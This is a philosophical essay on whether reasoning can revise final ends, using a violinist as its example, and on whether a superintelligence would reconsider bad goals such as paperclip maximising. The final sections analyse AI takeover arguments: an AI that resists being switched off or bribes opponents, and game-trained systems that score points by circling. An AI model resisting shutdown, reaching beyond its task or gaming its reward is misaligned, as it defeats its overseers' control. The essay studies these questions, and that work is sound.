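The American philosopher John Dewey thought it was a mistake to value an end separately from what it takes to achieve it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he illustrates this with Charles Lamb's comic tale about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, people taste the meat, and from then on they burn down houses whenever they want roast pork. Dewey argues that this is absurd only because we judge the end together with the means. According to Garver, he also thought that belief in ends in themselves contributes to fanaticism. That might be a good reason to discourage the belief, but it isn't evidence that there are no such ends.

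Suppose that Nadia's quartet never forms, and she tours as a soloist for two seasons. She spends two hundred nights a year in hotels, plays through shoulder pain, and has caught herself hoping that a friend would play badly in a competition. She imagined none of this when she used to picture a concert career. With these facts as new premises, she concludes that the career she wanted is not worth having.

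This conclusion can be read in two ways. On the first reading, Nadia still wants the career for its own sake but has decided that it isn't worth the hotels and the pain. She would gladly take the same career without them. The Humean is right about this case, because Nadia has traded one end off against others without changing any final end.

But she may no longer want the career at all. She used to admire the people who had it, but she stopped when she learned what competing does to her and her friends, and she wouldn't want an easier version of it either. In that case she has given up a final end, for a reason she can state and someone else can dispute. The Humean could point out that she already cared about being a good friend, which may well explain why the discovery mattered to her. But it doesn't follow that she ever wanted a concert career as a means to being a good friend.

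Dewey's argument works best when a drawback of pursuing an end is part of the end itself. For example, competing with rivals is harder to separate from a soloist's career than staying in hotels is.

### Ends achieved by acquiring other ends

Nadia now has no career she wants, and she would like one. Schmidtz calls this kind of end "maieutic", after the Greek word for midwifery. A person achieves a maieutic end by coming to have other ends. His main example is Kate, a teenager who wants to settle on a career but doesn't know which one. She decides to become a surgeon and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake.

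Schmidtz argues that Kate could choose surgery in order to have a career and still hold it as a final end, because the reasons for *choosing* an end can differ from the reasons for *pursuing* it. Kate chose surgery because she wanted to settle on something. Once she had achieved that goal, she still cared about surgery. If she had instead become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would have had no reason to continue once she stopped wanting prestige.

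Nadia wants work that she can devote herself to. She might reason that teaching children music would use her talents and be difficult enough to hold her interest, and that other people would depend on her. From what she knows of herself, she would probably also come to care about her pupils' playing for its own sake. She therefore concludes that she should take up teaching. If her prediction is right, she will gain a final end, that her pupils become good musicians, and she will no longer have the end of finding something to devote herself to, because she will have achieved it.

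She takes these considerations from Schmidtz's list of what to look for in an end. In his example, Kate also plays jazz guitar for its own sake, but her friends can't stand her playing, so it can't give her the sense of competence she gets from medicine. He offers no general procedure for ranking ends, and points out that people don't have one for choosing means either. For example, someone who needs a car and can't decide which is best will eventually do better to buy one than to keep looking.

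Schmidtz agrees with much of the Humean reply. He uses only means-end reasoning, and says that he has shown final ends to be rational "as choices, not as ends per se". Nadia took up teaching to have something to devote herself to, but that may not be why she still teaches, and her behaviour could show that it isn't. Schmidtz imagines that Kate's husband dies in a car accident. If she had loved him only as a way of having someone to love, she could go straight back to looking for someone, but she can't. Similarly, if Nadia turns down a more absorbing job because of what would happen to these particular pupils, she no longer teaches just to have something to devote herself to.

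So reasoning can lead someone to a new final end, even if they reason only about means. But in Nadia's case, reasoning only leads her to choose an activity, and years of habit and affection then produce the new end. She could have used the same argument to justify taking a drug that would make her love teaching. Schmidtz explains how acquiring an end can be a good idea given the ends someone already has, much as in Bostrom's example of people who decide to have a child. He doesn't claim to show that people can discover that an end is worth having in itself.

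### Learning from experience what matters

Elijah Millgram argues in *Practical Induction* (1997) that people learn what matters from experience, in roughly the way they learn facts from observation. In his dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, he treats attention to pleasure as a way to find out which things are desirable in themselves, and examines how love or friendship can help people adjust their ends rationally.

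To see how this differs from Schmidtz's proposal, suppose that Nadia was never looking for anything to devote herself to. She still wants a concert career, and she takes a few pupils on Saturdays for the money. Her premises are observations:

- Almost every Saturday, she is absorbed in the lessons and pleased when a pupil improves.
- Her concerts leave her cold, even when they go well.
- Tiredness, money and the company don't explain the difference.

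She concludes that helping someone learn to play is worth doing for its own sake, and that performing matters less than she thought. Teaching, which was a means, has become a final end, and performing is no longer one.

This is reasoning because further evidence could undermine it. If all the concerts took place during a winter when Nadia enjoyed nothing, she would learn very little about concerts from them. Mill was in low spirits when he lost interest in reform, so his loss of interest may be equally poor evidence about reform.

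A Humean might say that Nadia wanted pleasure all along and found that teaching supplied more of it. We could test this by offering her lessons with actors who only pretend to improve. While teaching, she would believe they were learning and would enjoy the lessons just as much. If she would accept the offer, then pleasure was probably her end. If she would refuse because nobody would be learning anything, she was treating pleasure as a sign that something else mattered.

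A better objection is that the pleasure may not be a sign of anything. A thermometer reading is evidence because there is a temperature for it to measure. If an end is worth having only because someone wants it, then Nadia's Saturdays caused a new desire, and she mistook it for a discovery. Millgram needs there to be something for her to get right. Facts about whether she would go on caring about teaching if she knew it well might be enough. She could be wrong about those facts, and they fit Williams's broad view of deliberation. To claim that teaching would matter even if neither Nadia nor anyone else could come to care about it, Millgram needs a much stronger view about value than her experience can support.

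### Working toward a value one only partly understands

Nadia also had to acquire her love of music. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who try to acquire a value they do not yet fully grasp. One of her examples is a student in a music appreciation class who doesn't yet love classical music but wants to. The student can't fully explain why the music is worth the effort, because she hopes to learn that from the class. Callard calls the reasons such people act on "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a better understanding than the person has so far.

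Suppose at fourteen Nadia played the violin to win prizes. Her teacher loved a piece by Bach that she found dull. She could tell he was hearing something in it, because now and then she heard a little of it herself, and it seemed a better reason to play than prizes. So she decided to work on the piece for the sake of whatever he heard, though she couldn't have said what that was. By seventeen, she was playing Bach for its own sake. Her final end might at first have been winning or her parents' approval, but it had become the music.

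In Schmidtz's account, the older end sets the standard for success. Teenage Kate wanted a career, and any career she could settle into would have satisfied her. But Nadia might have come to enjoy the Bach in some shallow way without hearing what her teacher heard, and so have failed by a standard she couldn't have stated when she began.

The Humean will say that Nadia had the relevant desire from the beginning, since she wanted to hear whatever her teacher heard. This is plausible and explains why she started, but it explains much less about where she ended up. Her desire at fourteen was too vague to determine which of two performances came closer to satisfying it. She learned to judge that by listening and practising, and from her teacher's corrections. Calling her love of Bach at seventeen the same desire, now satisfied, mostly relabels the change.

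It is harder to explain how aspiration differs from indoctrination. A recruit to a cult also half sees something, trusts a teacher who claims to see more, and works hard to see it too. The difference may lie in how easily the learner can find out that the teacher is wrong. Nadia could have discovered that there was nothing more to hear in the piece by listening to other players or asking another teacher. She could also have told her own teacher that it still bored her without his treating this as a moral failing. A cult makes these checks difficult. On this view, whether someone is reasoning toward a new value is a matter of degree, and they may not be the best judge of it at the time.

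### Choosing a life one cannot yet imagine

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that some experiences limit how much of this reasoning a person can do in advance. People can't properly imagine these experiences until they have had them, and the experiences also change what they care about. Her examples include having a child and the fictional case of becoming a vampire.

In standard decision theory, a person compares actions by their expected utility,

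$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o),$$

which is the value $u(o)$ of each possible outcome $o$, weighted by how probable the outcome is if they take action $a$. Suppose Nadia is deciding whether to have a child. If she can't know what being a mother is like for her until she is one, she can't fill in $u(o)$ by imagining it. If motherhood would also change what she values, she has two utility functions to choose from, the one she has now and the one she would have later. She might now prefer touring to motherhood, and as a mother strongly prefer motherhood to touring. The formula doesn't say which preference to use.

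She could ask other parents, and most may say they are glad they had children. But a choice can change people in ways that make them satisfied with it. Schmidtz describes a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important, partly because he is losing the capacity to find anything else important. His satisfaction is real, but it is poor evidence that he chose well.

Paul's argument is strongest against the reasoning that Nadia took from Schmidtz, because that reasoning relied on a prediction. She may have good evidence that she would come to love teaching, but still be unable to tell beforehand how much that love would be worth to her. The argument is weaker against Dewey's and Millgram's proposals, in which people judge an end after some experience of pursuing it. It hardly affects Nadia's choice of a quartet over an orchestra, since she has played in both.

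Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to find out what it is like and who they will become. This gives Nadia a reason she can understand now, but only if she values that kind of discovery. Callard thinks people usually work toward new values over a long period rather than acquiring them through a single decision. A gradual approach helps a good deal where it is possible. Nadia can teach one child for a month before she takes on ten, and change her mind if it goes badly, but she can't try having a child for a month. She may have to decide whether to become a parent without trusting any ranking of the two lives, at a point when further delay would also decide the matter.

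## Whether full reflection would lead everyone to the same ends

Nadia's reasoning changed what she wanted, but she reasoned from things she already cared about, such as her father and her friends. A violinist who cared about neither could have considered the same facts just as carefully and kept her solo career. Goals could follow from intelligence only if reasoners who began with very different ends finished with similar ones. Otherwise, we can't tell what an intelligent agent wants without knowing what it wanted when it started.

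The agreement could be partial. If everyone who reflected fully came to reject cruelty, there would be no fully reflective torturers, even if people still disagreed about music and sport. But the agreement would have to include reasoners with starting points as strange as the paperclip maximiser's.

### How the same reflection can drive two agents apart

Making one's ends fit together doesn't seem to be enough to produce agreement. Suppose two friends each want to be a war correspondent and also a parent who is home every evening. They realize that these ends conflict, so one gives up the career and the other gives up having children. Each friend's ends now fit together better, but the two friends have less in common than before.

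A constructed example shows how far this can go. It is only an illustration, and nobody reflects by applying a formula. Ada and Ben care about two things, knowledge and friendship. Each gives weight $w$ to knowledge and $1-w$ to friendship. When they reflect, they are more easily convinced by considerations that appeal to the end they already favour, so each round of reflection changes the weight as follows:

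$$w \;\rightarrow\; \frac{w^2}{w^2+(1-w)^2}$$

Ada starts at 0.60 and Ben at 0.40.

| Rounds of reflection | Ada's weight on knowledge | Ben's weight on knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The rule squares the ratio between the two weights, so Ada's ratio of 3 to 2 becomes 9 to 4 and then 81 to 16. Her weight approaches 1 and Ben's approaches 0. An agent at exactly 0.50 would stay there, but even the slightest preference either way would grow. Reflection thus takes two people who began with a mild disagreement to nearly opposite ends. Each also has less internal conflict than before, so both have improved by the standard of coherence.

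*Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* raises a related worry about defining the right values as whatever one would hold at the end of reflection. On this definition, any values could be right, even maximising bricks, simply because someone's reflection led to them, so Ada and Ben would both end up right.

To make Ada and Ben meet, a rule would have to move every starting weight towards the same resting point. For example, the rule

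$$w \;\rightarrow\; \frac{w+0.70}{2}$$

takes Ada to 0.650 and then 0.675, and Ben to 0.550 and then 0.625. The gap between them halves each time, and both approach 0.70. More generally, a rule $f$ is sure to bring all agents together if there is some number $k$ below 1 such that

$$|f(a)-f(b)| \le k\,|a-b|$$

for any two starting weights $a$ and $b$.

It is hard to explain where the 0.70 comes from, because it can't come from whatever Ada or Ben happened to care about at first. With beliefs, the world often provides a common endpoint. Two people who disagree about whether a coin is biased will usually come to agree if they watch enough tosses, because they are both responding to the same coin. Agents could also converge by adjusting to each other. If Ada and Ben each moved a quarter of the way towards the other's weight after every conversation, they would both approach 0.50. But two people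 who started at 0.90 and 0.70 would approach 0.80, so this only produces agreement among people who talk to each other. Philosophers who expect all reasoners to converge need something that, like the 0.70, would give them the same endpoint wherever they started.

### Smith's fully rational agents

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that the desires of fully rational agents would converge. He also defended the Humean view that every action done for a reason involves a desire, and he wanted to show that this view is compatible with objective moral truths that can motivate people. He proposed that what is desirable is whatever we would want if we were fully rational. According to Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), Smith's fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes using one's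 imagination, not being depressed, and trying to make one's desires coherent. None of this requires wanting anything in particular. If Smith had counted people as rational only when they cared about others, his claim that their desires converge would have been trivial.

Smith claimed that all fully rational agents would have the same desires, and that if they wouldn't, nobody would have any reason that justified acting one way rather than another. He thought that a desire which an equally rational person might lack is arbitrary, and so can't justify anything. He required agreement among all possible rational beings, because if agreement among actual people were enough, the moral facts could differ between possible worlds. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) imagines that everyone alive wants only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. In some other possible world,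 everyone might want only something else, and the moral facts there would then be different.

Smith's view allows rational agents to have different tastes, as long as they agree about what to do given a certain taste. Someone who prefers beer can agree that if she preferred wine, she would have a reason to go to the wine bar. But Sobel, borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, points out that only some preferences are tastes. Someone who dislikes spinach is usually willing to eat it if she comes to like it, while someone who opposes cruelty doesn't want to be cruel even if she comes to enjoy it. Gibbard calls the opposition to cruelty an ideal. For Smith to be right, rational agents would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and share all their ideals, including personal ones such as wanting to dress fashionably even if one stops caring about clothes.

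Smith's evidence for convergence came mostly from history. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* quotes him as saying that "moral argument tends to elicit the agreement of our fellows". He thought the best explanation for this agreement was that people were discovering the same moral truths. He also noted that argument had helped end disputes that once looked as entrenched as today's.

Sobel replies that people come to agree for many reasons besides good arguments. They may share an upbringing or a religion, or the people who would have objected may be unable to. Killing dissenters, as Sobel remarks, doesn't make the survivors right. Smith needs repeated cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Even these would be evidence about humans, who have similar bodies and needs, while Smith's claim is about all possible reasoners. Much of the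 agreement in the historical record may also have come from people adjusting to one another, as Ada and Ben could.

The claim is also easy to refute because it demands complete agreement. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* discusses the philosopher Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who sees no reason not to harm people outside his organisation. If this criminal is fully rational, Smith should doubt that there are any moral facts. Sobel doubts that so much depends on unanimity, since he would surely still have a reason to avoid pain even if some other rational agent had different desires. Similarly, Lenman argues in *Michael Smith and the Daleks* that people can have moral commitments without expecting all rational agents to share them. These replies may well show that morality can survive without convergence, but they give no reason to think that a sufficiently intelligent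 agent is bound to be decent.

Smith now accepts that his defence of convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each make their views as coherent as they can. Each considers the other's premises and rejects them on grounds he finds satisfactory. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks roughly that right and wrong depend on principles people could not reasonably reject. To say which of them started from bad premises, Smith would already need to know what is desirable, and the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to settle that. In 1994 he blamed such cases on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now says he failed to show how to identify either without assuming the answer.

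### An end that seems irrational in itself

If some ends are mistaken whatever else a person wants, reasoning could rule them out without relying on coherence. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a possible example, a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much and that he will be the one who feels it, and when Tuesday comes he minds his pain as much as anyone would. His preference doesn't rest on any odd or false belief about Tuesdays, so a Humean can't criticize it on that ground. Parfit concludes that the man's pattern of concern is irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain.

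The philosopher Sharon Street defended the man's rationality in a 2009 paper. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes her point that if his preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are in conflict. On Monday, he is happy to have scheduled an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets it. This conflict may explain much of why he seems irrational, and a Humean can object to it without claiming that anything is wrong with indifference to Tuesdays.

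We could remove the conflict by supposing that he doesn't mind his pain on Tuesdays either. He would then be consistent, but it would be less clear that he is in agony, because wanting pain to stop seems to be a large part of what makes it so bad. So the version of the case that seems most clearly irrational involves a conflict, and without the conflict it's much harder to say what his mistake is.

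Street uses the term "ideally coherent eccentrics" for agents whose values are bizarre but consistent and who get all the facts right. She accepts that they have reason to do what their values imply. She thinks this sounds absurd mostly because we picture a human being, who would almost certainly have other values that conflict with the bizarre ones. Someone with only the bizarre values would be more like an alien than a strange human.

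Parfit can answer that he never took coherence as the standard. Most of us are more confident that future agony gives us a reason to avoid it than we are of any theory that implies otherwise. This is a good reply to the question of whether the man is irrational. But it gives us little reason to expect that more thought would end his indifference, since he already has all the relevant facts.

Even if every reasoner gave up indifference to future Tuesdays, they wouldn't agree on much. Some might still care only about themselves, others only about their families, and others only about mathematics. To show from Parfit's example that goals follow from intelligence, one would have to find similar faults in nearly all possible ends.

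### What valuing anything might commit an agent to

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard starts from the fact that people value things at all, so her argument is meant to work whatever they value. It goes roughly like this:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They need an answer before they can go on.
2. They answer by relying on some idea of who they are, which Korsgaard calls a practical identity. For example, a psychiatrist keeps her patients' secrets because that is part of being a psychiatrist.
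3. A person could give up most of these identities. But the need to have *some* practical identity comes from being a reflective animal, which is what Korsgaard means by our humanity.
4. So anyone who takes their identities to give them reasons must also value their own humanity, because their reasons depend on it.
5. Reasons are not private, so they must value other people's humanity too.

She gives the example of a communitarian who argues that people need ties to particular communities. He is arguing on behalf of all human beings, so he already values something wider than his own community. This shows how reflection could broaden someone's concern. However, the communitarian chose to speak for everyone, and a nationalist who cares only about his own people's traditions has not.

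Step 4 is also open to doubt. A hungry man has a reason to eat because he is an animal that gets hungry, but he doesn't have to think it is valuable to be such an animal. Korsgaard would say that when he decides his hunger is worth satisfying, he treats his own needs as important. That may be true, but a complete egoist also treats his own needs as important.

Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, an article on Korsgaard's lectures, describes a coherent Caligula. Caligula was a Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty, and Gibbard imagines a version of him who wants above all to make other people suffer and has no values that conflict with this. This Caligula seems able to accept Korsgaard's first four steps, so only step 5 could give him a reason to stop. He asks whether his love of torture gives him a reason to torture, decides that it does because that is the sort of emperor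 he is, and values his own humanity as the source of his projects.

Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone doesn't establish step 5. If my humanity gives me reasons, then I have to admit that yours gives you reasons, but not that it gives *me* any. She therefore turns to Wittgenstein's argument that no language could be intelligible to only one person. She thinks reasons, like meanings, can't be private in this way. A victim who asks her tormentor "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" obligates him to stop, and he can't escape that obligation by hearing her words as mere noise.

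But understanding someone's reason is different from sharing it. A chess player may see why her opponent wants to protect his king without having any reason to help him. Caligula likewise understands his victims, which may be part of why he enjoys their suffering. Korsgaard herself says that Wittgenstein's argument only rules out a language that nobody else could *in principle* understand. A parallel argument would only rule out reasons that nobody else could understand, and Caligula's are easy to understand.

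Korsgaard's defenders can say that Caligula is coherent only because Gibbard describes him that way. Someone could also describe a person who has squared the circle with a ruler and compass, and that wouldn't make it possible. So the example can't refute Korsgaard on its own. But mathematicians have proved that nobody can square the circle this way. To show that a coherent Caligula is impossible, Korsgaard would have to find a contradiction in his values, and step 5 doesn't seem to provide one.

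### Why be an agent?

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects to all arguments of this kind. He attacks constitutivism, which Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, describes as the hope of grounding normativity in norms or aims that are constitutive of agency. Even if Korsgaard is right that nobody counts as an agent unless they value humanity, Caligula can reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent", something very much like an agent but without that commitment. *New Shmagency Worries* explains the objection by comparing chess with "shmess", a slightly different game. The rules of chess don't give anyone a reason to play chess rather than shmess.

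Some constitutivists reply that no one can opt out of agency. Asking for a reason to be an agent is already thinking like an agent, so Caligula can't ask Enoch's question from outside agency. *The Shmagency Question (2015)* holds that both sides have overestimated the objection because they misunderstand where the authority of agency's norm comes from. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent. This seems right, since parents have reasons to look after their children whether or not they had any reason to become parents.

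However, these answers are about what reasons an agent has, not what motivates it. A Caligula who plans brilliantly may never ask why he should be an agent, and so may have no use for the answer.

Smith's newer argument for convergence also starts from agency, and it is more modest than his first. He says some kinds of thing come with their own standard of success. For example, a good parasite succeeds in feeding at its host's expense, and we can say so without approving of parasites. Smith thinks a good agent *robustly* does what it has most reason to do, meaning that it would still do so in different circumstances.

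An agent may fail to get what it wants because it later wants something that conflicts, or because other agents interfere. Smith argues that an agent is more robust if it wants everyone to be able to pursue their aims, wants not to interfere with anyone, including its own later self, and lives among others who want the same. He concludes that all ideal agents would share these two desires. Parfit's man, who on Monday arranges agony for himself on Tuesday, would then not be an ideal agent.

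Smith no longer expects ideal agents to agree about everything else. He now thinks it's good that their other desires are arbitrary, because this leaves people free to choose how to live. Someone who loved paperclips above all could keep making them, as long as they gave enough weight to helping others and not interfering in others' lives. How much weight is enough remains vague, and Smith suggests that people would have to settle it partly by agreeing on social rules. Even this limited convergence would matter a great deal if it applied to every intelligent agent.

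It is doubtful that full reflection would lead everyone to the same ends. Smith considers agents who get their way by dominating everyone else, and counts them as less than ideal because they would fail if they were less powerful. But the success of his own ideal agents also depends on circumstance, partly because they live among other ideal agents. In a world where many others are willing to interfere, an agent might achieve more of what it wants by becoming powerful than by caring about everyone's freedom. Smith can say that it would then be a worse agent, though he defers the argument that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one. Even if he is right, Enoch's question still applies, because an intelligent planner could understand what makes a good agent without wanting to be one, just as we can understand what makes a good parasite without wanting to be one.

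## Whether a superintelligence would judge its own goals

Many people find it hard to believe that a superintelligence would devote itself to a worthless goal, such as making paperclips. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than humans in virtually every domain of interest, and working out what is worth wanting is presumably one of those domains. People can ask whether their goals are any good, so a machine that out-thinks them should be able to ask too. It is natural to expect it to stop making paperclips once it had.

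### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this expectation to criticise the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction. They reconstruct the argument roughly like this:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would then be unable to control it.
2. An AI of any level of intelligence can have any goal.
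3. So a superintelligent AI might have goals that lead to human extinction.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. People who expect AI to escape human control are imagining *general* intelligence, the kind humans have, only more of it. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, skill at finding means to given goals. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. Treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence wouldn't help, because the thesis would then cover only that part.

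Müller and Cannon also ask whether instrumental intelligence alone could make an AI dangerous. The program AlphaGo plays Go better than any human and threatens nobody, because it evaluates only moves on the board. To become a threat, a successor would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They see no reason why a machine that can reason this far beyond the game would fail to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

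This may be because staying switched on and bribing the opponent help the machine win, while noticing that other things matter more does not. Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, and general intelligence to an army's general, who may choose to lose a battle in order to win the war. But the general has changed only an instrumental goal. She still wants to win the war, and in the example she never asks whether it is worth fighting.

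A defender of the argument can also easily avoid the charge of ambiguity by replacing the second premise with the claim that a *generally* intelligent AI could have a final goal that leads to human extinction. The argument then uses a single notion of intelligence. Müller and Cannon think the new premise would need substantial new arguments, since they expect a generally intelligent agent to be able to revise its goals. So the disagreement is about whether general intelligence includes something that would make an agent give up a bad goal.

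Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, hold that a machine isn't really intelligent if it doesn't do what there is good reason to do. This would settle the question by definition, since a brilliant paperclip maximiser would be impossible, but the machine would be just as dangerous under another name, as Caligula would be if we called him a "shmagent" instead of an agent. Wright and Sparks mainly want engineers to design machines that reason about which ends are good, a recommendation that would be unnecessary if such reasoning came automatically with competence.

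### Reflection that changes nothing

Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a superintelligence might fail to act on reflection about its goals:

- It is unable to reflect on them.
- It is able to reflect on them but doesn't.
- It reflects on them but never revises them.
- It revises them but doesn't act on the revision.

They reject all four because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that a generally intelligent agent can revise its goals, but not that every such agent will, so a superintelligence might not.

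In his reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström considers the possibilities one at a time. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because the definition of superintelligence requires it. He also agrees that it would act on any revision, because he defines an AI's goal as whatever the AI acts to bring about. This definition is reasonable, but it means that a machine that concludes its goal is worthless and keeps pursuing it anyway counts as having reflected on the goal without revising it.

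He is less sure how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, though it would constantly review its instrumental ones. People step back to consider their lives more than other animals do, and he says "extrapolating wildly" from this might suggest a superintelligence would do so even more. But he thinks the answer may depend on how its makers designed it.

Häggström expects a superintelligent machine to revise its goals only rarely, because it would judge any new goal by its current one. A bargain with a stronger AI might be an exception. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a supremely intelligent paperclip maker couldn't see that, by some more fundamental measure, ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that the goal of a machine that changed course this way would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier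 goal, not just making paperclips.

He later concedes that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, such as making paperclips, which is part of what his critics doubt. The answer also explains away every possible revision of a final goal, as an appeal to a deeper end can in the cases of Mill and Nadia.

Häggström gives a more useful answer to why a machine's insights would not extend to ethics. He distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. He thinks the Go machine might, for the same reason, reject the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. That claim is false if "utility" means games won and the killing wouldn't affect how many games the machine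 wins.

Someone who believes in objective value will object that "negative utility" was not supposed to mean this. So Häggström tries meanings that don't depend on the machine's goal. The machine could accept that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, or would leave the world with less pleasure and more suffering on balance, and still see no reason to care, since its only goal is to win at Go.

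Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers and answer every question about what one ought to do, yet have no motive to act on its answers. In Dung's view, it would probably be able to reconsider its goal but might not want to.

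This seems right as a reply to anyone who infers good behaviour directly from moral understanding. However, it relies on the Humean view that nothing motivates a machine unless it serves a goal the machine already has, and that may not be true of every possible agent. Dung only needs it to be true of some possible superintelligences to show that a superintelligence *could* keep a bad goal. He would need to know a good deal about how people are going to build a superintelligence to show that it probably would keep one.

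### Why people might be different

If human motivation worked the same way, it would be hard to explain how people ever revise their final ends. Dung suggests that human final goals may be basic biological drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen. People don't reason themselves out of wanting to breathe, and a machine's desire for paperclips might be just as fundamental.

This defends the claim that final goals don't change by counting a goal as final only if it doesn't change. In a short summary of his paper, Dung defines final goals in the usual way. Nadia's concert career fitted that definition, though it isn't a biological drive. It's less clear that oxygen fits, since most people want it only to avoid suffocating. Even if reasoning can't change biological drives, we would still need to know whether a machine's goal was more like hunger or more like a career.

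Dung's other suggestion, that people and machines may get their final goals in different ways, is more convincing. Engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system receives a numerical reward and learns to behave in ways that collect more of it. The engineers choose the reward, and the system can become very good at maximising almost any reward they choose. Some systems trained on video games have found ways to score points without playing the game as its designers intended, for example by moving in circles indefinitely, and their skill did not lead them to pursue a more sensible goal.

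But this is evidence about a method of training, and Dung leaves open whether any simple reward could train a system to handle a wide range of complex tasks in the real world. If only certain rewards could, general ability would place some restrictions on goals. He also counts a system as having a goal when its behaviour fits a certain pattern. That is a sensible way to describe a game-playing program, but it doesn't show much about whether the program wants points for their own sake, the way Nadia wanted to play music. Dung accepts that intelligence and final goals may turn out to be independent in machines but not in people.

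According to Häggström, people lack clear insight into their final goals, if they have any, so they try out different goals until something resonates. On his account, the paperclip maximiser is rigid because it is clear about its goal, and human flexibility is not a sign of greater intelligence. He may be right, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be that clear about its goals. If its goals were as muddled as ours, it might revise them much as we do.

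### Learning what the goal is

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a machine's goal would have to start out unclear. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or would snap when used. It also doesn't specify whether clips still count once there is no paper left to clip, or nobody left to clip it. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so a machine with a goal of any complexity must learn some of what its goal is.

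Petersen sees an obvious problem with this, which he calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine adjusts its final goal for a reason, it must be using some further standard, and meeting that standard looks like its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything.

Petersen's solution is for the machine to specify a vague final goal by making its aims and beliefs cohere, much as Nadia did with her career. He thinks coherence is substantive enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself. A machine that did this would be reasoning about its final goal while learning what that goal is.

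He finds this kind of reasoning in a design that Bostrom favours. The machine considers many possible utility functions and asks how likely each is to be the right one. It then scores an outcome $w$ by taking the average

$$\bar U(w) = \sum_U P(U \mid w)\,U(w),$$

where $P(U \mid w)$ is its confidence, given that outcome, that $U$ is the right utility function. Suppose a machine is 80% confident that only usable paperclips count and 20% confident that anything in the shape of a paperclip counts. It can make 300,000 usable clips or a million useless ones. The usable clips score 300,000 on either view. The useless ones score nothing on one view and a million on the other, for an average of 200,000, so the machine makes usable clips. If it became only 50% confident that clips have to be usable, the useless ones would average 500,000 and it would switch to making those.

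So a change in what the machine believes can change what it pursues. However, some criterion has to settle which utility function is "right", and this criterion looks very much like a final goal that the machine never revises. Petersen admits that nobody knows how to write such a criterion, or how the machine would update its confidence. He may still be right that there is no sharp difference between learning a goal and finding means to a vaguer one. But that would turn Hume's dilemma into a question of how to describe the machine rather than resolve it.

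Learning a goal is also some way from learning a *good* goal. As with Ada and Ben, making one's ends cohere can lead to very different places. Petersen gets to ethics by a longer route:

1. A coherent agent aims its future selves at its own goals.
2. Software can copy, split and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a different machine that carries on its goals.
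3. Looking backwards, the machine stands in the same relation to its designers, who aimed it at theirs. So what they wanted is relevant to what its goal is.
4. There is no sharp line between the goals of its designers and those of other people, or other creatures.
5. The machine will therefore look for goals that cohere with everyone's, and this is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

If this works, a machine told to make paperclips will guess why anyone would want them and make useful ones. Even if its designer wanted everything turned into paperclips, the machine would consider her goals alongside everybody else's.

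The steps about sharp lines are doubtful, because two things can be clearly different even if no sharp line separates them. Everest is clearly a mountain, though there is no exact height at which a hill becomes one. Similarly, a machine could treat its designers' intentions as good evidence about what "paperclip" means and a stranger's hopes as no evidence. Knowing what its predecessors wanted also doesn't oblige an agent to want the same thing. A woman may understand exactly why her grandmother hoped she would become a nun and still choose another career.

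Petersen makes an exception for simple goals. If engineers could specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape, size and permitted tolerances, the machine would have nothing left to learn about its goal. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He thinks Bostrom's estimate would be lower, but says that his own still leaves good reason for caution.

### Moral learning as part of general learning

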